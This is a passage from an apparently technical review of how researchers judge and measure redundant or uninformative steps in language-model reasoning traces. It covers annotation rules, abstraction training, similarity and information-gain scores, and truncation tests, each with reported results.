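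Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, provide evidence that this kind of repetition can help. They trained models on solutions that first list the sub-questions, then quote the facts needed for each calculation before doing it. When they removed the list and the quotations from the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's accuracy barely changed on ordinary GSM8K problems, from 89.2% to 88.6%, but fell from 82.3% to 66.8% on versions with an irrelevant fact added. The quotations are verbatim, so an overlap test would have flagged them. The experiment removed the list and the quotations together, so either could have produced the benefit.

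Restatements and abstractions follow from the question, but a step that settles an ambiguity does not. If the question said only that the baker sold "half in the afternoon", a model would have to decide whether this meant half of the 48 or half of what was left. Choosing either reading adds new content, even if the step mostly reuses the question's words.

*CoTJudger* includes a DeepSeek-R1 trace for a problem in which a phone shows 3:52 and the task is to find how many minutes pass before it next shows 2, 3 and 5 exactly once each. The model had to decide whether the display reads "3:52" or "03:52". Li, Shi and colleagues mark five later points at which the trace returns to this decision, sometimes changing it. A changed decision doesn't restate the earlier one, so the entailment test wouldn't flag it. Yet the trace is looping, which a reader can only see by looking at more than two steps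 at a time.

The four tests can identify the new route in a re-derivation such as step 5, but they can't determine whether it was worth taking, since that depends on how likely the first result was to be wrong. Annotators often have to decide anyway, and they choose different labels depending on their instructions.

### The rules that annotators follow

*CoTJudger* has different labels for repetition, for extracting and organising what the question gives ("Problem-Deconstruction"), and for turning that information into equations ("Equation-Setup"). Under a separate instruction for finding repeated steps, a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant.

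In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) label each step "necessary", "redundant" or "uncertain". Problem analysis, planning, formalisation and intermediate calculations count as necessary. Checking a correct result, or deriving it again by another method, is usually redundant unless it exposes an error or adds essential justification. A step with both kinds of content is labelled uncertain.

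Pan and colleagues label each step as valid, faulty, invalid reflection or redundant. A redundant step repeats previous reasoning, adds no useful content or elaborates unnecessarily on steps that were already valid. The judge is given the problem and up to three steps on either side of the one being labeled, so it can't detect when a step repeats something from much earlier in the trace.

Min and colleagues compared each step only with the one before it. GPT-5-mini labelled a step redundant if it mainly restated, rephrased, verified or looped over information in the previous step.

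Applied to the rolls trace, with the equation added as an extra step, these rules would probably give the following labels:

| Step | Li, Shi and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats the question | Problem deconstruction | Necessary, if it counts as analysis | Valid or redundant | None, as no step comes before it |
| Equation for the sales | Equation set-up | Necessary | Valid | Redundant, if the previous step gives the same facts in words |
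| 4. Six rolls remain | Conclusion | Necessary | Redundant | Redundant |
| 5. Check by subtraction | Verification | Redundant | Valid or redundant | Redundant |

The clearest conflict is over step 4. Nie and colleagues tell annotators to count a step as necessary if it states an explicit conclusion that moves the reasoning forward, and generally also if it states the final answer. Pan and colleagues use almost the same kind of step as their model example of redundancy, a sentence that gives x = 6 as the solution just after another step has found it.

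Two methods would disagree about which step is redundant in a published trace from R1. When R1 added up the first nine positive multiples of 5, it got 225 from one formula in step 8 and again from another in step 10. Li, Shi and colleagues look for the shortest sequence of steps that still leads to the correct answer, which here includes step 10 but not step 8. Under the rules in *ATTNPO*, step 8 would be a necessary calculation and step 10 a redundant branch.

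That trace's opening restatement is also part of the shortest sequence, but this doesn't show that R1 needed it. The method can bypass checks, corrected errors and replaced approaches, and it drops steps that GPT-5 labels irrelevant, but it can't bypass a step labelled as problem deconstruction. The repetition check compares each step only with earlier steps, not with the question, so it can't detect an opening restatement either.

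The agreement figures measure different things. Li, Shi and colleagues ran their whole procedure three times and found that the labels matched 92.1% of the time, so GPT-5 was consistent with itself. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label the same steps. The three models' agreement score was 0.64 on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.59 on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.60 in *TRACES*. Neither the 92.1% nor the scores from Nie and colleagues measure agreement with human judgement.

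Even that moderate agreement came under favourable conditions. Nie and colleagues chose 300 problems that the smaller model nearly always solved, because exploration on harder problems can look redundant and still contribute to the solution. Their instructions also told the annotators that the final answer was correct, and a check looks less useful to someone who already knows it will find nothing. They kept only the steps on which all three models agreed, which removed the borderline cases from the data.

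### Prompting and training for abstraction

In 2023, Huaixiu Steven Zheng, Swaroop Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced step-back prompting, which elicits abstraction by having a model answer a more general question before the original one. For example, when the question is how the pressure of a gas changes with its temperature and volume, the model first identifies the physical principle involved, then applies it. With Google's PaLM 2-L, this raised accuracy on the MMLU test by 7 percentage points in physics and 11 in chemistry.

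The general question can't be a restatement of the original, since it leaves out the particular values. But the technique relies on the model to choose a suitable level of generality. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were poor at imitating worked examples of abstract reasoning, and trained models to reason abstractly instead.

AbstRaL builds the transfer test into the model's task. A larger model first replaces the numbers in the question with symbols. In the rolls problem, in0 would replace the 48, and in1 and in2 would replace the fractions. The model being trained then writes a solution in those symbols, such as out0 = in0 × (1 − in1) × (1 − in2). A script extracts the equations, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in.

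Gao and colleagues first trained models to imitate GSM8K solutions rewritten in this form. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One reward was for equations that gave the correct answer. The other was for equations close to the reference solution:

reward = maximum × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer version)

Here the edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions of symbols that turn one set of equations into the other.

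For the main test, the researchers took 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also tested the models on the full GSM8K test set, with and without an irrelevant fact added to each problem. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model and method | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | GSM8K | GSM8K with an irrelevant fact |
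|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, prompted with eight examples | 38.0 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, AbstRaL | 44.0 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted with eight examples | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 96.0 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |

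The smaller model improved on everything. The larger one did worse on the original problems but better on the altered ones, possibly because it had seen some of the originals in earlier training. On problems with an irrelevant fact, its advantage over reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions was less than one point. The equation solver contributed little, since the larger model scored 90.0% on the problems with new names and numbers when it did every stage itself.

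The abstraction also depended on the ordinary sentences around it, some of which were quotations from the question. When Gao and colleagues trained the models to go straight from the question to the equations, accuracy on the problems with new names and numbers fell from 90.2% to 69.3% for the larger model and from 44.6% to 23.1% for the smaller one. They suggest that reasoning in symbols alone is difficult for models because most of the reasoning examples in their training are in natural language.

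Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, use a broader idea of abstraction. Theirs are short texts in ordinary language that describe a technique, a useful fact or a common mistake. They call such a text z useful for a problem x if

average accuracy given x and z > average accuracy given x alone

A restatement could also meet this condition, since a second copy of the question can raise accuracy. A further check by Qu and colleagues rules that out. They gave a model the abstraction without the problem and confirmed that it got no correct answers in 16 attempts. A full copy of a solvable question would fail this check, and so would a hint that contained the answer.

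The transfer test is almost the reverse of the substitution test, because it works better for abstractions of a method, while the substitution test suits shortened versions of a problem. "48 rolls, one eighth left" is a shortened version that can replace the problem, since it is enough to get the answer, 6. "Multiply the fractions that remain" describes the method, and nobody can get 6 from it without the problem.

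To create training examples, Qu and colleagues had Qwen3 models attempt each problem and OpenAI's o4-mini summarise the useful patterns in the attempts as hints. On 90 visual puzzles, most of them in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark, these hints raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved in one attempt from 14.0% to 18.0%, and the share it solved within 16 attempts from 24.7% to 33.2%. Part of the gain may come from o4-mini's greater ability, since it wrote the hints after seeing attempts at the same problems. On school mathematics, most combinations of models and hint lengths gave no improvement. Hints helped only when they were detailed and the model using them was capable enough to follow them.

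RLAD then trains two models together, one that writes abstractions and one that solves problems with them. The writer's reward equals the solver's average success. A writer that solved the problem and passed on the answer would earn the highest reward, so Qu and colleagues instruct the writer not to reveal the solution and have another language model check that it hasn't. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, they report an average improvement of 44% over DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a single model to write long traces.

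## How is the informativeness of a step measured?

Annotators often disagree about which steps are redundant, and asking them about every step of a long trace is slow. Researchers have therefore written formulas that score steps automatically. Some compare a step's text with earlier text, some measure how much the step raises the probability of an answer, and some measure how predictable the step's words are. The same step can score well on one measure and badly on another.

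### Similarity to earlier steps

To compare meanings, a program first turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between two texts is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A step's redundancy is its highest cosine similarity with any earlier step.

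Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built a set of 18 automatic scores for traces, most of them on comparisons of this kind. Their Repetition-Step score looks for the most similar pair of steps in a trace h₁ to hₙ:

Repetition-Step = (1 − the highest cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) with j < i) / 2

Higher scores are better. A trace with two identical steps scores 0, and a trace of completely unrelated steps scores 0.5. A second version, Repetition-Token, matches individual tokens between steps instead of whole steps. Because both versions use only the most similar pair, a trace with one copied step scores no better than a trace with ten.

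Neither version compares a step with the question, so restating the question at the start doesn't lower a trace's score. Other ROSCOE scores do, but they are higher when the steps are closer to the question. Informativeness-Step, for example, averages how well the steps match the question's sentences and how well the question's sentences match the steps. A trace that copied out the question sentence by sentence and then stopped would get a perfect 1. The score makes sense for its main purpose, catching steps that ignore or misreport the given facts, but it doesn't measure whether a step adds anything to them.

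Measuring repetition by similarity also penalises separate calculations that share wording. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a gardener has two plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. The trace calculates 2 × 40 = 80, 80 + 18 = 98, 1 × 40 = 40 and 98 − 40 = 58 in similarly worded sentences. It has no listed error, but its ROSCOE repetition score was 0.01, almost the worst possible. A trace about the volume of three boxes scored better, at 0.46, although it ended by multiplying 360 by 1 to get 360 again, which counted as a repetition error.

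A threshold that works for one set of problems may fail on another. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95 on one of their similarity scores would pick out traces with an added repetition in EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with step-by-step proofs. On a set of commonsense explanations, the same threshold would flag nearly every trace, including those without repetition.

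Even an accurate similarity score does not measure whether the repetition was useful. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave 28 reasoning models 422 questions that were easy enough for much smaller models to answer reliably. They used DeepSeek-V3 to divide each trace into rounds, each ending where the trace reached the correct answer. Later rounds were increasingly similar to earlier ones, which they take as a sign of redundancy. They are probably right for such easy questions, but every round solves the same problem and reaches the same answer, so even an independent check would look much like the first solution.

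### Information gain towards an answer

The usable information described earlier leads to a different kind of score. A researcher cuts the trace after each step, asks a model for the final answer and reads off the probability that it gives to the answer a. The gain from step i is the change in the log-probability:

gain(i) = log₂ P(a | question, steps 1 to i) − log₂ P(a | question, steps 1 to i − 1)

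For the rolls trace, the results might look like this. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Step | Probability of the answer 6 afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | |
| 1. Repeats the question | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2. One eighth is left | 0.55 | 3.20 |
| 3. 48 / 8 = 6 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 4. Six rolls remain | 0.97 | 0 |
| 5. Check by subtraction | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The abstraction in step 2 gets most of the credit. The division that produces the answer gets less, because a model that has the fraction can nearly do the division unaided. Step 4 gets none, although it shares hardly any words with step 3. Step 1 gets a little because, in this example, a second copy of the question helps the model slightly.

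The gains add up to the total change, log₂(0.98 / 0.05) = 4.29 bits, so if two steps contain the same information, the earlier one gets the credit.

#### Which answer to measure

Published versions of this measure differ in which answer they use. Ton and colleagues use the correct answer. Their version therefore only works on problems with known answers, so it suits research better than everyday use.

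Prasad and colleagues measure informativeness towards the answer the trace reaches, whether or not it is correct. Suppose step 2 of the rolls trace mistook the three quarters sold for the part that remained, which would lead to 18. That step might raise the probability of 18 from 0.04 to 0.60, a gain of 3.9 bits, while lowering the probability of the correct answer, 6, from 0.06 to 0.01, a loss of 2.6 bits. The mistake would be the most informative step when measured towards the trace's own answer. Prasad and colleagues intend this, because they treat informativeness and correctness as separate properties and score correctness separately, so a high gain alone is not a sign of good reasoning.

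*Think or Not?* (2025) measures a step's information gain as the drop in entropy, Hᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the entropy over a list of candidate answers, given the question and steps 1 to i. This works without an answer key, but a step also scores well if it makes the model more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model is evenly split between 6 and 18 rolls, and a misleading step raises the probability of 18, the wrong answer, to 0.98. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.14, so the step scores 0.86 bits. The paper therefore adds a version for the correct answer, although the printed formula has its sign reversed, so a helpful step gets a negative value. A list of candidates is easy to draw up for multiple-choice questions but not for problems whose answer could be any number.

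#### Whether the score takes the question into account

As explained earlier, a score has to condition on the question if a copy of it is to earn credit only when a second copy helps. *Think or Not?* does this, but the formula in *RECEVAL* leaves the question out:

gain(i) = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

The training description confirms that the model's input contains only the steps, so a step that copies the question can count as new information.

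The effect is probably stronger on GSM8K. There, Prasad and colleagues had the model predict the question followed by the answer, and averaged the log-probability over all the tokens. The rolls question is about 25 words long and its answer is one number, so nearly all of the score would depend on how well the model predicts the question. Step 1 repeats the question almost exactly, so it could easily come out as the most informative step in the trace.

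Their final experiments also gave the model only the two steps before the one being scored. This detected useless steps slightly better than using all the earlier steps, possibly because a useful step stands out more when the model has less context. But with this limit, a step that copies something from much earlier in the trace can count as new.

### Similarity and information gain compared

To compare their scores with ROSCOE's, Prasad and colleagues added useless steps to correct proofs from EntailmentBank. If a proof contained "the northern hemisphere is a kind of place", they might repeat the sentence, add a machine-written paraphrase that called the hemisphere "a sort of location", or add a true but irrelevant sentence such as "daylight is when the sun shines". A good score should be higher for the original proofs than for the altered ones.

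They measured this with Somers' D, a statistic that compares every altered proof with every unaltered one:

D = share of pairs ranked correctly − share of pairs ranked the wrong way round

A perfect score has a D of 1, and a random ranking has a D of 0. Without ties, a D of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Golovneva and colleagues chose this statistic over the better-known Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form also counts pairs where both traces have the error or neither does. No score can rank such pairs correctly, so if half the traces have the error, even a perfect score has a τ of about 0.5.

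| Score | Verbatim repetition | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ROSCOE, repetition scores | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ROSCOE, all alignment scores | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ROSCOE, all similarity scores | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ReCEval, information gain | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

ROSCOE's scores become less reliable as the wording of the added step differs more from that of earlier steps. Information gain does about equally well on all three kinds of useless step, because it depends on what the step contributes to the answer. It is clearly worse than ROSCOE at finding verbatim copies, which a simple text comparison finds easily, and only slightly better on paraphrases (0.68 to 0.64).

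Both ROSCOE and the score from Prasad and colleagues had an advantage in the comparison. For each kind of error, Prasad and colleagues reported the best result from each group of ROSCOE scores, which favours groups with many scores. They had also trained the model behind their own score, Google's T5-large, on correct proofs from the same dataset.

Information gain had a smaller advantage on GSM8K traces that a language model wrote and people marked for errors. For redundant or irrelevant steps, Somers' D was 0.55 for information gain and 0.51 for ROSCOE's repetition scores. Both reached 0.87 for repetition, but Prasad and colleagues note that such errors were very rare in this set, so the figure is unreliable.

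They also used the scores to choose the best of 20 traces that FLAN-T5-XXL, a 2022 model from Google, wrote for each GSM8K problem. A single trace written by taking the most probable token each time gave the right answer 17.3% of the time. Choosing by ROSCOE's repetition scores raised this to 18.6%, choosing by information gain to 18.7%, and choosing by information gain and the correctness scores together to 20.5%.

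The choice of reader also affected D. Training GPT-2 XL (2019) on the proofs raised the D for paraphrases from 0.60 to 0.66. LLaMA-7B, a larger model from 2023, reached 0.70 without such training.

### Where information gain misjudges a step

Some steps help only later. A step that names a variable or decides which quantity to work out first may leave the answer as hard to guess as before, and all the measured gain then goes to the calculation that follows. Prasad and colleagues found that only 72.7% of the correct proofs had a positive gain at every step. When they grouped consecutive steps in twos, 87.7% of the proofs had a positive gain in every group, and when they grouped them in threes, 92.0% did. This suggests that many of the steps with no gain prepared for the next one or two. Since a whole trace gets the score of its least informative step, one such step can give a good proof a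 low score.

Useless steps can also have a positive gain. After the researchers added a useless step, 35% to 39% of the proofs still had a positive gain at every step.

In *Think or Not?*, early steps could have a negative gain. On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, the uncertainty of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose before it fell. *Think or Not?* suggests that the first steps corrected an overconfident guess by introducing other possibilities. Such a step improves the reasoning but scores lower than a row of dots that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

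Gains are also small when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. After step 3 of the rolls trace, that probability is 0.97, so all later steps together, including the check, can add at most log₂(1 / 0.97) = 0.04 bits, whatever they contain. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.90 before it wrote anything, the whole trace could add at most 0.15 bits.

QwQ-32B already leaned towards the right answer before its first step on questions it went on to answer correctly, most noticeably on tests of academic knowledge and common sense. A low gain on such questions may show only that they were easy for that model. A fairer test would score the same trace with a weaker model, or use problems that the original model usually gets wrong without a reasoning trace.

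A wrong step can have a positive gain, even when the score uses the correct answer. Ton and colleagues scored steps from PRM800K, a collection of solutions that versions of GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. People had marked each step as positive, negative (wrong) or neutral (ambiguous or unhelpful). The average gain was 0.168 for positive steps, 0.058 for negative ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. Some wrong steps may still contain useful partial results, but ranking steps by gain would place many errors above harmless padding.

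Averages can also hide poor performance on individual steps. In another test, Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write GSM8K solutions in which every multiplication was wrong. The average gain was 0.026 for multiplication and around 1 for addition, subtraction and division, so the faulty operation was clear. But when they used the gain to judge individual steps, it was right only 72% of the time and wrongly flagged 62% of the correct steps.

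### Surprise and density

A step's own wording also provides a measure that needs neither an answer nor a second step for comparison. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gave it in advance. Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a text into a single number:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

Predictable text has a low perplexity. A word-for-word repetition is usually very predictable to a model that has the original in its context, so low perplexity can be a sign of restatement. But surprising text can be useless too, like the square of 8,051 in the factoring example.

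Researchers disagree on whether predictability is good or bad. *ROSCOE* treats it as a sign of coherent writing. One of its scores is 1 divided by the perplexity of the whole trace under GPT-2 Large, with all the previous steps as context. Copying an earlier step would tend to improve that score.

A related measure is the entropy of the next token, which is the surprisal that a model expects there on average. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, define the information density of a step as the average entropy over its M tokens:

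density = (1 / M) × Σ Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy at token t. The idea comes from a hypothesis in linguistics that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading their listeners. If good reasoning worked the same way, a stretch of low density would be a warning sign.

On AIME 2025, the information density of correct traces fluctuated at first, then settled and fell almost to zero by the end. Wrong traces stayed roughly level, with occasional sharp spikes. Low density near the end of a trace is therefore typical of a successful solution, because once a model has the answer, its next sentences are easy to predict. For example, "So six rolls remain" has a low density because step 3 had already reached that answer.

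Gwak and colleagues then used these patterns to choose one of five traces for each problem. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, traces were right 40% of the time on average. Choosing the trace with the fewest sudden jumps between steps raised this to 53%, and choosing the one with the most uneven density overall raised it to 52%. Choosing the most even trace lowered it to 33%.

The benefit of smooth transitions between steps was fairly consistent across the three models tested, but the benefit of overall unevenness was not. On HMMT 2025, another competition set, the most even traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were right 27% of the time and the most uneven ones 18%. These sets are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of five percentage points is one or two problems.

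### Four signals combined

Since each measure has gaps, Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, combined several in a method called CAID, short for Context-Aware Information Density. It uses two small models, one for embeddings and one (GPT-2 Small) for perplexity, and doesn't need the correct answer. For a step in position t, the signals and rules are:

| Signal | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
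| Local similarity | cos(step, previous step) | Remove if above 0.85 |
| Relevance | cos(step, question) | Remove if below 0.25 |
| Density | log(perplexity of the step) / length of the step | Merge if below 0.1 |
| Semantic delta | 1 − cos(trace so far, trace so far with the step added) | Merge if below 0.03 × 0.95ᵗ |

CAID keeps a step that triggers none of the rules. To merge a step, a language model rewrites it more briefly and combines it with the text before it. Merging is meant for steps whose content matters but whose wording is too long. The threshold for the semantic delta falls by 5% with each step because later steps usually change the overall meaning of a trace less.

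The density formula partly measures length, because it takes the logarithm of perplexity, which is already an average per token, and divides it by the length again. If length is counted in tokens and the average surprisal is 3, every step of more than 30 tokens falls below the threshold, however informative it is.

CAID would probably miss step 1 of the rolls trace. No step comes before it, so the similarity rule has nothing to compare it with, and a copy of the question gets the highest possible relevance. CAID would be more likely to catch step 4. Lee and Yu give a nearly identical example from a human-written GSM8K solution, where "Each child's ticket is $4" follows a calculation that gives 4 dollars per child. CAID marks that sentence for merging because of its low semantic delta.

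The similarity rule also misses repetition between steps that are far apart, such as a copy of step 2 after step 5. ROSCOE would find the copy because it compares every pair of steps.

### Steps that are true but unnecessary

To test CAID against other evaluators, Lee and Yu built a test set called RIV-GSM8K by adding over 20,000 unnecessary steps to 7,473 GSM8K solutions. They used five kinds of inefficiency, which they illustrate with a step that multiplies 10 adults by 8 dollars to get 80:

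- Duplication repeats the step exactly.
- Paraphrase rewords it as "10 multiplied by 8 equals $80".
- Decomposition replaces it with four small steps, which identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result.
- Circular reasoning divides 80 by 10 to get 8, then multiplies 8 by 10 to get back to 80.
- Irrelevance adds true remarks, such as that the adults spent their money on tickets and not on snacks.

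A program made the duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Lee and Yu checked 30 of GPT-4o's examples of each kind. All of the circular ones and 29 of the irrelevant ones met their conditions. Decomposition failed in four cases, mostly because a step as simple as 3 × x = 30 can't be divided further.

They compared CAID with two types of evaluator. Process reward models, such as ThinkPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, are trained to judge whether each step is correct. ReasonEval also has a score for redundancy. The figures below are the percentages of steps that each evaluator kept, so a good evaluator has a low figure for the added steps and a high one for the original steps.

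| Evaluator | Duplication | Paraphrase | Decomposition | Circular reasoning | Irrelevance | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 66 | 73 | 79 | 48 | 15 | 96–99 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78 | 73 | 76 | 38 | 3 | 91–96 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86 | 89 | 82 | 91 | 85 | 87–93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 95–96 |
| CAID | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 48–58 |

The process reward models kept most of the unnecessary steps of every kind, because they are trained to judge correctness and a copy of a correct step is also correct. More surprisingly, ReasonEval kept between two thirds and four fifths of the duplicates, paraphrases and decomposed steps, even though it scores steps for redundancy.

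CAID's perfect result on duplicates follows from its design. If each copy comes directly after the original, the cosine between them is 1, which is above 0.85. The test therefore doesn't show how well CAID would handle the more scattered repetition in reasoning models' traces.

CAID also keeps only about half of the original steps, and an evaluator that rejected every step would get a perfect 0 on all five kinds of added step. A fairer measure is the share of original steps an evaluator keeps minus the share of added steps it keeps. By that measure, CAID is still the best on duplication, paraphrase and decomposition, but ReasonEval-34B scores higher than CAID on irrelevant steps (88 percentage points versus 36) and circular reasoning (56 versus 46).

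Lee and Yu argue that the original solutions are inefficient. CAID marked only 184 of the original steps for removal and 11,715 for merging, and left the rest unchanged. Many of their examples look wordy, such as a sentence that describes a multiplication next to the multiplication itself.

They also tried deleting the steps that CAID flagged, using GSM8K traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the full traces, the model answered 82.0% of the problems correctly. After they deleted the steps that failed on similarity, relevance or density, accuracy rose to 84.5%. When they also deleted the steps with a low semantic delta, which had barely changed the overall meaning of the trace, accuracy fell to 76.7%. By then they had removed 72.5% of all steps, so the number of deletions may explain part of the loss, but some of the low-delta steps may also have been useful to the model.

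## How is it tested whether a step was necessary?

Scores such as similarity and information gain only predict which steps a model could do without. To test a prediction, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. The main tests differ in what they remove and how much the model may write afterwards.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|
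| Truncation | Removes everything after a given step | Usually only the answer |
| Single deletion | Removes one step and keeps the rest | Usually only the answer |
| Minimal core | Removes steps one by one for as long as the answer stays the same | The answer |
| Replacement | Swaps a step for a different one and removes everything after it | A new ending |
| Chance of success | Removes everything after a given point | Many new endings |

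A step can be necessary under one of these tests and unnecessary under another.

### Cutting the trace short

In a truncation test, the researcher shows the model the question and the first k steps of its own trace, then adds the marker that ends its reasoning, so that it must answer immediately. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran this test on four reasoning models from 2025. Each model wrote three traces for each of 60 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems. The researchers tested only the 1,880 traces, out of 2,520, that reached the correct answer. A program divided these into steps at paragraph breaks and before words such as "So" and "Wait".

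The critical point, k*, is the smallest number of steps after which the model answers correctly. For a trace of N steps,

removable share = 1 − k* / N

Suppose a model gives the right answer to the rolls problem, 6, only once it has seen step 2. Then k* is 2 and the removable share is 1 − 2/5 = 60%. Zhai and colleagues also gave the partial traces to an outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, with these results:

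| Model | Problems | Average steps | Median k* | Removable for the model itself | Removable for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
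| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The models could do without the last 61 to 93% of their steps, compared with only 31 to 60% for the outside reader. The removable share was smaller on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest of the five MATH-500 levels, it fell from 73% to 46% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B.

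These figures are hard to interpret because the shortest trace in the test had one step. A model that can solve the rolls problem without written reasoning will answer correctly after step 1. The test will then count 80% of the trace as removable, the highest value possible for five steps, and step 1 as necessary, although it only repeats the question. Because every cut keeps the beginning of the trace, truncation can never show that an opening restatement is unnecessary.

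In six of the eight rows, the median critical point was one step. This would be expected if the models could often have answered without a trace, in which case the removable share mostly measures how long the trace was.

Two traces from DeepSeek-R1 have similar shares of removable steps, 98.8% and 99.3%, but for different reasons. In an 86-step trace about the domain of log x², the first step already gives the answer, that x can be anything except 0. The other 85 steps reach the same result in other ways and go over which logarithm the question means. In a 141-step trace about seating people in a circle, the first step sets up a counting method but doesn't contain the solution. The reader still gave the right answer, so it must have done the counting itself or recognised the problem.

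The same uncertainty affects the comparison with GPT-4o-mini. The gap between the two readers was largest for Qwen3, at 57 to 60 percentage points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is particularly good at extracting answers from text in its own style. But Qwen3 may have solved many of the problems from the question alone, which GPT-4o-mini could not do without writing anything down. A test with an empty trace would help distinguish between these explanations.

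Wang and colleagues tested an empty trace and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, answered only 15.7% of 1,000 GSM8K problems correctly without written reasoning. In the addition task described earlier, its accuracy without running totals was 34.4% for lists of 4 numbers but only 1.2% for lists of 32. A correct answer after part of the trace is cut is therefore much more informative for the longer lists, because the model almost never gets those right without running totals.

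Taking the first successful cut also makes the removable share look larger. A lucky guess after step 1 sets k* to 1, even if the model would answer wrongly after steps 2 to 10. Zhai and colleagues instead measured how often a reader was right after seeing a fixed fraction of a MATH-500 trace. The reader needed at least the first half of the trace to reach 75 to 85% accuracy.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look. To check their method of dividing traces, Zhai and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-R1 measurement on MATH-500 with four minimum step lengths. The four results differed from each other by less than one percentage point, but all were close to 76%, and the paper doesn't explain why the main result was 69.0%.

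Finding the critical point requires the correct answer, so a model can't use it to decide when to stop. Zhai and colleagues instead tried ending a trace as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. On DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces, this removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often restates an intermediate result before it goes on to the final calculation, so a repeated number is a poor sign that the work is finished.

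### What the model may write after the cut

Whether a step seems necessary depends on how much working the model can do after the step is removed. Zhai and colleagues allowed almost none, because their prompt opened the final-answer box and their script read only what the model put in it. If the rolls trace were cut at step 2, the model would have to divide 48 by 8 without writing the division down.

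If the model is allowed to keep writing after steps are removed, it can replace them. Wang and colleagues tested this with correct traces from the addition task. They hid one running total and everything after it, then let the model continue from the last visible total. With lists of 32 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a wrong answer in 53.2% of cases when the cut came in the first 15% of the trace, 21.1% when it came between 15% and 70% of the way through, and 12.4% when it came later.

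They conclude that early steps matter most. But the design doesn't isolate individual steps, because an early cut also removes more of the later ones. After a cut at the third total, the model has 30 additions left to do, compared with three after a cut at the thirtieth. More additions give it more chances to make a mistake, even if each total matters equally. About a fifth of the wrong answers after early cuts were not arithmetic errors, because the model gave the last visible total as the final one.

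In another experiment, Wang and colleagues again showed the model only the first few totals for 32 numbers and let it write freely. It was right just 1.5% of the time, compared with almost half the time after similar cuts in the experiment above. The instructions differed, and Wang and colleagues don't reconcile the results, so it's unclear how much this kind of model benefits from being free to continue.

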